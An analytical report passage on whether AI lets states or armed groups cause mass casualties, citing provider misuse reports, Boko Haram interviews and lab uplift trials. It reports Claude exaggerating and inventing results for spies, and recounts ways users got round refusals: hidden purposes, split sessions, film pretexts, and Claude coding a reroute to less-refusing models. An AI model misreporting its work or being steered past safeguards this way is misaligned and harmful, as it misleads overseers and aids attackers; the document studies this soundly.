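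Most of the old logic still applies to a finished weapon. Somebody has to make, store and move it, and nobody will believe it had an innocent purpose, however much software went into the design. The logic would change if AI made it possible to design weapons that are harder to trace. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, raise this possibility in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They mention sophisticated cyberattacks and biological weapons with delayed effects, and suggest that an attacker could also use AI to flood the public with false accounts of who was responsible. They present these as things that might happen and give no example.

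A finished product can also be software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), a consultant in Bamako used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes he worked with Mali's state intelligence service. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned his account. A government could build a sabotage tool the same way and give it to a proxy, and no AI company could switch it off.

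### Tracing a biological attack

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI calls its investigation one of the largest and most complex in the history of law enforcement, yet it took almost seven years, until August 2008, to name Bruce Ivins publicly as the culprit. Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

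This case counts against the argument that a shocked and powerful country will always find out quickly who attacked it. The investigation was enormous, and for years it pursued the wrong leads. Another scientist, Steven Hatfill, became known around the world as a suspect in 2002, and the government later cleared and compensated him. Early press reports had linked the powder to Iraq. If the president had acted on those reports, he would have punished a state that had nothing to do with the letters.

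A committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* include a reply to that review, in which investigators said they had relied on the whole investigation and that the laboratory work was only one part of it.

However, a lone insider is among the hardest culprits to find, because he has no accomplices to inform on him and no orders to intercept. A state that supplies a group creates both, so the anthrax case probably overstates how long a sponsor could stay hidden.

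Laboratories can now read a microbe's genetic code far faster and more cheaply than in 2001. Researchers have also built software that compares an engineered piece of DNA with published designs and suggests which laboratory made it. The software can identify only laboratories whose designs are in its database, and a secret weapons programme wouldn't publish its own. Investigators also have to realise that there has been an attack. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed careless food handling until the cult fell apart a year later. In January 2025, five years into the COVID-19 pandemic, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence, and other American agencies disagreed. A leader could therefore reasonably expect *p* to be well below the nuclear figure after a biological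 attack, and expect any retaliation to come late.

### Cyberattacks, and two governments that rented a model

Cyberattacks can be quicker to trace, partly because some attackers now use AI services whose providers keep records. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

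People chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive security tests. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. The main weakness was that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check everything.

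The other case is a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and makers of drone parts. The operators had automated much of the work, from preparing the deceptive emails to sorting the stolen data. Their AI agents also monitored whether security products had detected the group's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. People still chose each target, but otherwise stepped in mainly to refine these routines.

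In both cases a state used the AI directly, and used it for spying, which falls far short of a catastrophe. Both governments had large cyber forces but still rented a commercial product, so they evidently judged the benefit to be worth the risk of exposure. That isn't surprising, since espionage rarely brings punishment worse than sanctions and indictments.

The two cases give mixed evidence on attribution. Anthropic needed only about ten days to map GTG-1002's operation, and it published its findings two months after it first noticed the group. A provider can see things that a victim can't. In another operation, for example, Anthropic could tell that two of the people involved were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The link from the operators to a government is less certain. Anthropic didn't publish its grounds for calling GTG-1002 state-sponsored, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue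 of hacking methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic says only that its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reports that tie the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Two old clues to who is behind an attack are also becoming less useful. The first is sophistication, which investigators used to treat as a sign of a state. Anthropic has stopped doing so because individuals with AI now run operations that used to require a team. The second is the provider's records, which identify the wrong customer when attackers use stolen access keys.

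Governments that want deniability may soon have less need for human proxies. States already route cyberattacks through criminals and other countries, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains, and AI agents placed around the world could do the same job with few features that link them to their makers. An agent doesn't boast or defect, but it may still make things up, as Claude did for GTG-1002, so its *r* isn't 1 either. For cyberattacks, using agents makes state transfer less attractive because the sponsor can get deniability without handing a capability to anyone.

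### How the method spread

Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that GTG-1002's techniques would proliferate, because the group had relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Ten months later the company reported that the same way of working had spread to "every class of actors" it investigated. Suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Some attackers used freely downloadable software that reproduces much of the set-up.

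No state gave these people anything, as far as Anthropic could see. They may have imitated the spies, or they may have hit on the same obvious idea with the same tools, since the cases had no connection with one another. Either way, the spread took less than a year and involved no sponsor whom anyone could have deterred. (The evidence comes from one company's view of its own customers, and Anthropic selected the most notable cases.)

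### What a group still needs a sponsor for

If a group can rent or download a capable model, it has little reason to accept one from a government that will want something in return. JISS (2025), an Israeli security think tank, describes how online fundraising and recruitment already give armed groups independence from state sponsors. CSIS expects AI to reinforce the trend towards decentralised and lone-actor violence. The Yemeni cell that worked on missile software used Claude Code, a commercial service, even though Iran has supplied missiles in Yemen for years.

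However, Kempkey and colleagues point out that a group with help in planning must still get materials, build the device and put it in place undetected. A sponsor can supply a laboratory, controlled materials and a town where the police don't come. AI could make this support more valuable. A group gains little from a good laboratory if nobody knows how to use it. If a model can supply some of the missing expertise, the same laboratory becomes more dangerous, even though the sponsor has given nothing that looks like a weapon.

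A state that gives a group only safe territory can still face retaliation. The Taliban hosted al-Qaeda and refused to hand over its leader after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States overthrew them within weeks, even though they had supplied no weapon for the attacks. A government that lets a group run a biological laboratory on its soil would have to expect a similar response after a mass killing, so *C* stays high for this kind of help.

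A sponsor can also pass on practical experience, such as how to use a weapon while the enemy is trying to jam it. Ukraine reportedly sent about 20 drone operators and 150 drones to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that took power in Syria in December 2024. Kempkey and colleagues cite this as a transfer of skill, but add that the aid played only a modest role and that the group had made its own drones since 2019. Mexican cartels also got quite far by themselves. Their drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, before reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train. Kempkey and colleagues nevertheless rate it as highly likely that skills from war zones will make catastrophic attacks more successful as AI advances. They are judging the direction of the change, not its size, and they assume that armed groups get access to capable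 AI.

That leaves restricted models, the one kind of AI that a group can't download or rent. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* and observe that companies usually learn of such dangers long before governments can respond. Companies own these models, so a government that wanted to pass one on would first have to buy access, force the company to cooperate, or steal the weights.

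The governments best known for arming militias aren't the ones with the best models. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* says Iran used generative AI for deceptive emails and online influence campaigns. The security company found no sign that Iran had built fully autonomous models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The list of states that both arm militias and control a model well ahead of the public ones is probably about as short today as Lieber and Press's list of nuclear suspects. The AI list could grow quickly if weights leak, because a state that stole a model could also give it away.

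### Is a government that encourages open release making a transfer?

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages developers to publish open-weight models, and China's government also promotes open-source AI. If a terrorist group later uses such a model in an attack, one could say these governments armed it.

Publicly releasing an AI model does not meet the definition of state transfer, because the model goes to everyone, including the government's own enemies, rather than to a chosen group. The motives also differ, since a government that backs public release wants to help domestic companies and win influence abroad. In a rough precedent from 2006, the US government posted captured Iraqi documents on a public website, and some turned out to contain detailed nuclear research. Critics called this reckless and the government took the website down, but nobody seriously accused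 it of arming terrorists.

The case for calling a model's release a transfer starts from what the government knew. Officials who left crates of rifles in every town square couldn't escape blame by saying they hadn't chosen who took them. The negligence doctrine for stolen nuclear material rests on the same reasoning. Calling it a transfer also fits the fact that nobody can undo the release of a model, whereas Washington could at least close its website.

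Everybody knows where a published model came from, so it can almost certainly be traced to its developer. This deters nobody, because the punishment is close to zero. No country is going to bomb another over a model that its own companies use every day. Generous and colleagues state that the United States cannot control what foreign nations release. Other governments can still argue, bargain and agree on common tests before a release, which is closer to trade diplomacy than to nuclear deterrence.

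The second answer has more force on responsibility than on deterrence. If a government's own tests showed that a model gives serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, and the government pressed for its publication anyway, it would differ from a sponsor only in not having picked a recipient. Any group it might have picked could download the model, as could everyone else.

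## What have armed groups and other misusers done with AI so far?

Nobody has publicly documented a government giving an AI model to an armed group. The groups and individuals in the public record got their AI from commercial services and used it for conventional weapons, planning and paperwork. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies that investigate their own customers. The rest comes mainly from former fighters who talked to researchers and from police who searched suspects' devices.

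### A missile workshop in northern Yemen

During an internal search for weapons work, Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that was running three missile programmes. Anthropic labelled the cell GTG-87001 in its September 2026 report. One programme was for a guided rocket with a flight computer about as powerful as a phone. Another was for a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and the third was for a family of missiles, including one with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound.

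The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, mainly to write the software that steers and stabilises a missile in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but others got through because the cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, none of which revealed the whole plan.

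The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and its members came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

It is hard to tell how much difference Claude made. The actors in Anthropic's weapons cases already had the hardware and knew how to use it, and the company saw only part of the Yemeni programme. The list of programmes is also better evidence of what the cell wanted to build than of what it could build, since a rocket that fails its test is far less advanced than a missile that flies 2,000 kilometres.

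Anthropic doesn't say whom the cell worked for. The Associated Press notes in *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) that the Houthis control northern Yemen, and the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich names them outright in an article for the security website Lawfare, republished by Homeland Security News Wire. The link to the Houthis is an inference, but a reasonable one, because nobody could easily test-fire rockets there without the Houthis noticing, and 2,000 kilometres is roughly the distance to Tel Aviv, which they have attacked.

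Even if it is right, Iran may have supplied parts or training for the same programme, because Anthropic could see only what the cell did with Claude. A group with a sponsor can also rent a model from an American company.

A small team in Russia, likely freelancers, used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could pick targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but tested the swarm only in simulation. They claimed to have funding from Russian state bodies. Anthropic couldn't verify this and doesn't think they were part of the state. They started in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity it stopped by August, so they got this far in three and a half months at most. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team did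 only ordinary freelance work.

### What former Boko Haram members describe

Juelich works at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy and has studied Boko Haram for almost a decade. Her July 2026 report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. They came from both main factions, Islamic State West Africa Province and its rival JAS. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

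They told her that the group began using AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that foreign jihadists, some with links to the Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders to use chatbots. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. They said the trainers provided laptops, set up accounts and explained how to get round the chatbots' refusals.

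Both factions then created special AI units. One former commander described a unit of 23 people in a solar-powered room, according to NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent their questions to the unit or to a commander, who asked the chatbot and passed on the answer.

The questions covered captured weapons, explosives, drones and attack plans. One man said AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another recalled sending 200 fighters on an attack and losing 60, and said the group learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Armies have taught small-unit tactics for about a century, so they weren't secret. The chatbot's advantage over a manual was probably that it could answer follow-up questions about the group's own situation.

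In the best-described example, Nigerian troops had dug trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle assaults. The fighters got the idea of jumping the trenches from a film in which motorcycles jumped over gaps. Pulse Nigeria's *Boko Haram now prompts AI?* quotes a former commander who says they told an AI system which motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and got step-by-step instructions. Mechanics then modified the motorcycles, and the riders practised repeatedly before the next attack. The mechanics and riders did most of the work, but AI reduced the trial and error, which is a real benefit because a failed jump can kill the rider.

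The chatbots refused some requests, but former members called this manageable because they could pretend to be working on a film, ask the foreign trainers for help or switch to another account. The AI companies responded that they prohibit such use and keep strengthening their safeguards. Juelich didn't test whether the same tricks would work on the latest models.

All of this is testimony. Mohammed (2026) notes in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the report relies primarily on the interviews. Only the AI companies could compare the accounts with records of what the group typed. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate what it could do or play down their own part in it. They may also be poor judges of how much AI helped. One said of the chatbot, "We believe it knows everything", according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko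 Haram use AI for acts of terror*. ADF Magazine writes that the interviewees were last involved in 2024, but they described training that continued into 2025, so some of them either left later or were repeating what others had told them.

On the other hand, members of two factions that fight each other described similar units and similar training from different outsiders. Much of what they described also consists of mundane details they had little reason to invent, such as who paid for the subscriptions. Boko Haram therefore probably used AI in an organised way. The size of the benefit is unknown, and Juelich doesn't claim to have measured it or that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't otherwise have carried out.

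### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

Anthropic's report also describes five biological cases. The company believes it is the first private firm to publish evidence of possible bioweapons-related misuse of its own platform. The users were working scientists who had bypassed the controls that keep Claude out of certain countries. Several had state funding or links to state laboratories. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

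Anthropic's safeguards worked best on the riskiest subjects. In May 2026 its biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity better. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the filter blocks such work on stronger models, the researcher had to use two weak ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help.

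The filter didn't stop the other three projects. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft one user's complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers used Claude to design molecules based on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical goals. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and it didn't cover experts designing new molecules. One of these experts told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, but a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished results from competitors.

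Reading the conversations more closely wouldn't settle the question of intent. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher would ask exactly the same things, only outside information, such as who employs the researcher or who funds the work, can help show which one is asking. Even the researcher may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose thousands of scientists mostly thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

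Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. The company concludes that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. There are good reasons to do this when the users are experts. But none of the five cases involved a known terrorist or armed group, so they provide very little evidence about whether AI could help one make a biological weapon. If they are misuse, they are closer to direct state use.

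The chikungunya case also shows how little a ban can achieve. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set up the platform to send biology questions to other models that refuse less. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

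### Plots in Europe and North America

Evidence about lone attackers comes mostly from police and courts. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The count excludes the many extremists who use AI only for propaganda. The article describes a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with help from AI.

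Some attackers carried out their plans. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him only information that was already public, along with warnings. In May 2025 a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four people. According to federal court papers, he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. The same month, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed classmates after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to DW.

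AI did not necessarily cause all of these attacks. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some attackers would be among them even if chatbots were useless for violence. Twenty years ago, police would have found web searches on the same suspects' computers. Establishing uplift requires knowing what each attacker would have done without the chatbot, and there is rarely public evidence of that. OpenAI in effect claimed that there was no uplift in the Las Vegas case, but the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

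Tests of chatbots show what an attacker could get by asking, but not whether the answers would make an attack succeed. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that about a third of the responses in a Tech Against Terrorism benchmark gave meaningful help beyond a web search. The US Government Accountability Office later got plausible attack plans from four commercial chatbots.

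### Why almost every known user rented a model

Nearly all the people in these cases used hosted models, as did the state-backed spies who broke into networks with Claude. But the record includes only cases that somebody noticed and published, so it can misrepresent how often each kind of model is misused. Suppose 100 groups use hosted models and another 100 use downloaded ones. If outsiders learn of 10 percent of the hosted cases and 1 percent of the downloaded ones, the record will contain ten hosted cases and only one downloaded case. Nobody knows the real detection rates.

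| How a case comes to light | Example | Would it reveal a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| A provider checks its own records | The Yemeni cell | No |
| Former members talk | Boko Haram | Yes, if they knew about it |
| Police search a suspect's devices | Plots in Europe and North America | Yes, if the device survives and they know what to look for |
| Researchers watch extremist forums | A user planning to attack a tower | Only if the user mentions it |

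In the last example, the security vendor Alice relays a report by the American broadcaster NPR that a user of an extremist forum researched explosives with an uncensored model for an attack on a well-known tower. This is a second-hand account of someone's research, so it is weak evidence, but a provider's records would never have contained the case.

Anthropic also learned of one model running on a private network. A defence researcher in China was using Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, and had also connected the software to a self-hosted model. Anthropic found out through the researcher's use of Claude.

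The Boko Haram interviews are a partial check on this bias, because a former fighter can describe a program on a laptop as easily as a website. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and they described accounts, subscriptions and refusals. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but a camp with laptops and solar panels would have struggled to run its largest models, so the group most likely used the hosted version. The preference for hosted models is therefore probably real in this case. It may not last, because the accounts mostly concern 2023 and 2024, when downloadable models were much weaker than they are now.

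Providers also miss a lot of what happens on their own services. The six conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's report come from China, Russia and Yemen, and none comes from Nigeria, although the former fighters named Claude among their tools. Much of the fighters' use predates the period the report covers, and Anthropic published only its most notable cases, so their absence doesn't prove that Anthropic missed them. Still, the public learned about Boko Haram's AI units from interviews, about three years after the group started using chatbots.

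The bias matters less for the other pattern in the record, that no documented case reached catastrophic scale. Nobody could overlook an attack that killed hundreds of people, and investigators would search hard for its causes, though they might miss that the attackers had used an AI model if the laptop it ran on was destroyed.

Boko Haram has killed more than 50 people in a single attack without help from AI. In February 2014, for example, gunmen killed 59 boys at a boarding school in Buni Yadi. Such a group could cross the numerical threshold again in an ordinary raid that it had discussed with a chatbot. Whether that would count as AI-enabled catastrophic misuse would depend on how much the chatbot contributed, which the interviews can't establish.

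### Do small gains add up?

Many terrorism researchers think AI is changing the efficiency of terrorism more than its nature. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves what terrorists can do. The version carried by Homeland Security News Wire adds that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS likewise expects them to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms, but it quotes the West Point article in support, so the two sources are not fully independent. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new types of attack.

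Breaking Defense agrees that the danger is largely conventional but finds that more worrying. Terrorist attacks with explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical attack by terrorists. Yet the AI companies' recent safety hiring and grants have focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with relatively little comparable work on conventional ones.

Juelich agrees that the known cases fall short of a catastrophe, but argues that many small improvements can make a whole organisation deadlier. The arithmetic supports her, because gains at different stages multiply. Suppose a group carries out 100 successful attacks a year and kills ten people in each. If AI lets it attempt 10 percent more attacks, raises its success rate by 10 percent and makes each successful attack 10 percent deadlier, it will carry out 121 successful attacks that kill 11 people each.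 The yearly toll rises from 1,000 deaths to 1,331, though each attack still kills far fewer than 50 people. The same improvements would add far fewer deaths for a lone attacker with a 1 percent chance of killing ten people, whose expected toll would rise from 0.1 deaths to 0.13. Because the same percentage gains add more deaths where the toll is already high, AI probably adds more deaths for now through established armed groups than through isolated individuals.

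Juelich also thinks that small gains can build up into new capabilities. She cites former members who said AI played an important role in learning to weaponise drones. This example is less convincing, because the Islamic State was dropping grenades from drones in Iraq years before ChatGPT existed, and the foreign jihadists who taught Boko Haram to use chatbots could have taught it to use drones directly. AI may have helped the group acquire the capability sooner, but the group would probably have acquired it anyway.

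Her argument may apply better to newer models than to those in the recorded cases. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, found some military and intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts. The recorded cases mostly involve older or weaker systems. The Boko Haram accounts go back to the chatbots of 2023, and the only misuse in Anthropic's report that involved the company's most capable classes of model was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Some of the former Boko Haram members told Juelich that they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group had so far used AI only for conventional weapons.

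## How far can AI take a small group towards mass casualties?

In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, tried to make weapons that would kill thousands of people. It had thousands of followers, university-trained chemists and biologists, and its own laboratories. Zhang estimates that its sarin programme cost roughly $69 million in 2026 prices. On the same basis, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and nearly all of the forty terrorist plots in a study of Western Europe cost less than $50,000.

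The cult got surprisingly little for its money. Its biologists tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released both in and around Tokyo without making anybody ill, as far as investigators could tell. The anthrax was a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines. The chemists did make sarin, which killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 in Tokyo nine months later. But the cult's factory for producing it by the ton never worked properly, and cult members rushed the Tokyo batch because they expected a police raid. That batch was impure, and the attackers had only a crude way to release it.

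### Six barriers

Aum's record suggests six separate barriers. The first is intent, since few groups want to kill indiscriminately on a large scale, and those that do have to keep wanting it through years of failure. The second is knowledge that a person could learn from a book or an expert's explanation. The third is hands-on skill, such as noticing that something in a dish looks wrong, which people learn only by doing the work. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. The fourth is getting materials. The fifth is producing enough of the weapon without the group poisoning itself or attracting the police, and the sixth is delivering the weapon to its victims.

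| Barrier | How Aum Shinrikyo fared | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Passed | Little |
| Knowledge | Passed for sarin, patchy for biology | A lot: a model explains, plans and answers follow-up questions |
| Hands-on skill | Enough for small batches of sarin, too little for biology | Something, if the user can describe the problem well |
| Materials | Passed, with the help of its own companies | Little, for physical goods |
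| Production | Failed on a large scale | Something, in planning and finding faults |
| Delivery | Crude | More where software does the steering, as in drones |

The last column is a judgement, and the evidence for it varies a lot from row to row.

A group has to get past all six barriers, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. If a model raises a group's chance of getting past the knowledge barrier from 20 to 80 percent, the group's overall chance quadruples. For a group that already had good chemists and an 80 percent chance, even a perfect model could raise the overall chance by only a quarter. Neither group gains anything if it can't get the materials.

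The barriers also differ by weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons for now because attackers who want them lack materials more than knowledge. It gives chemical weapons a lower priority than biological ones because a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, giving the authorities time to notice. A disease that spreads from person to person would not need repeated attacks. That explains why so much of the research on AI and mass casualties is about biology, even though Aum killed people only with chemical weapons.

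### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The best public evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 had ordinary internet access. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

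Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to use it. The researchers told them the goal of each task and left them to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

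The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is too small to show which group was better.

The results for individual tasks look slightly better for AI. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might make no difference or even reduce success,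 but they put the probability that it helps at about 85 percent.

The main result does not prove that AI gives no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent, but the novices did worse than all of them expected. The result does count against a very large effect, since the upper end of the interval is 2.6.

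The participants' behaviour helps explain why the gain was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI therefore submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as people without it. A novice can't easily tell when a confident answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because videos show careful technique. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

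Participants who used the models more didn't get better results either, at least in the cell task. This suggests that the danger doesn't simply grow with every question a novice asks, but it could also mean that people who were struggling asked more.

The trial's results can't be assumed to hold for later models. It began with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and the Gemini 2.5 series, and GPT-5 became available with only about two weeks left. Better models and specialised tools could reduce errors such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention one newer biology system that already does. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

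Other features of the design make the novices look more capable than novice attackers would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain controlled materials in secret, and join the steps together. The trial therefore measures the effect of AI on one barrier, with the others largely removed.

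### Better on paper than at the bench

Novices gain much more from AI on written tests than in the laboratory. Zhang summarises a trial from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, in which novices answering biosecurity questions with AI were about four times as accurate as those with an internet search. The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, from the same generation as those used in the Boston laboratory. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a fourfold gain on written questions and a possible 1.4-fold gain in laboratory work are what one would expect if hands-on skill is a real barrier.

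Anthropic ran its own planning trial with Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants who used the model without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. The ratio of about 2.5 was slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protection. Every plan still contained at least one critical failure, so a plan that scored 63 percent may be no more usable than one that scored 25 percent if the missing part is essential.

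The company applied the stronger protection to Opus 4 anyway because it could no longer rule out that the model needed it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers took similar precautions in 2025 after their tests couldn't rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It runs these expensive trials only on weaker models, to decide whether they can go without strong safeguards, and assumes that any model as capable as Opus 4 needs them. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it leaves no planning result for Opus 4.6. Anthropic instead compared the model with its earlier ones using automated tests, and Opus 4.6 did better than human experts on several. In one test of practical virology questions with images, experts scored 22 percent and Opus 4.6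 scored 48 percent. Judging by the Boston trial, such scores do not translate directly into success in the lab.

Anthropic concedes that it can't convert its test results into an estimate of real danger, partly because experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Someone who thinks it matters a lot will expect novices to keep failing no matter how much information models give them, while someone who thinks most of it could be written down will expect better models to supply it.

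### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic divides the danger into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological"). CB-1 covers existing weapons, and the fear is that a model would raise individuals or small groups with limited resources towards the level of experts. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did, in the hands of better-funded attackers who may have experts of their own. Anthropic calls CB-2 "inherently uncertain". In February it rated the CB-2 risk as low and the CB-1 risk as "very low but not negligible".

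Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in the reported tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating in July and also treats the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model.

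A CB-1 rating is a decision about precautions. It means that Anthropic is no longer willing to rely on gaps in the model's knowledge and instead depends on filters to block dangerous answers. The rating doesn't show that a novice with the model could build a known weapon, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that the average novice could.

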